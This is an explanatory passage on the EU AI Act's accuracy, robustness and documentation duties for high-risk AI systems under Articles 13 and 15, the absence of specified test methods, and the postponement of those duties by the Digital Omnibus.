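The European Union's AI Act will make some reporting mandatory for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for consistent performance throughout their life. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

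Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used, which means reporting accuracy on slices of the data. Since the Act names accuracy and robustness separately, a combined score would probably not be enough.

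But neither article specifies which perturbations to test, which formula to use or what score is high enough. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for this. Two providers could therefore both comply but publish robustness figures that are not comparable.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
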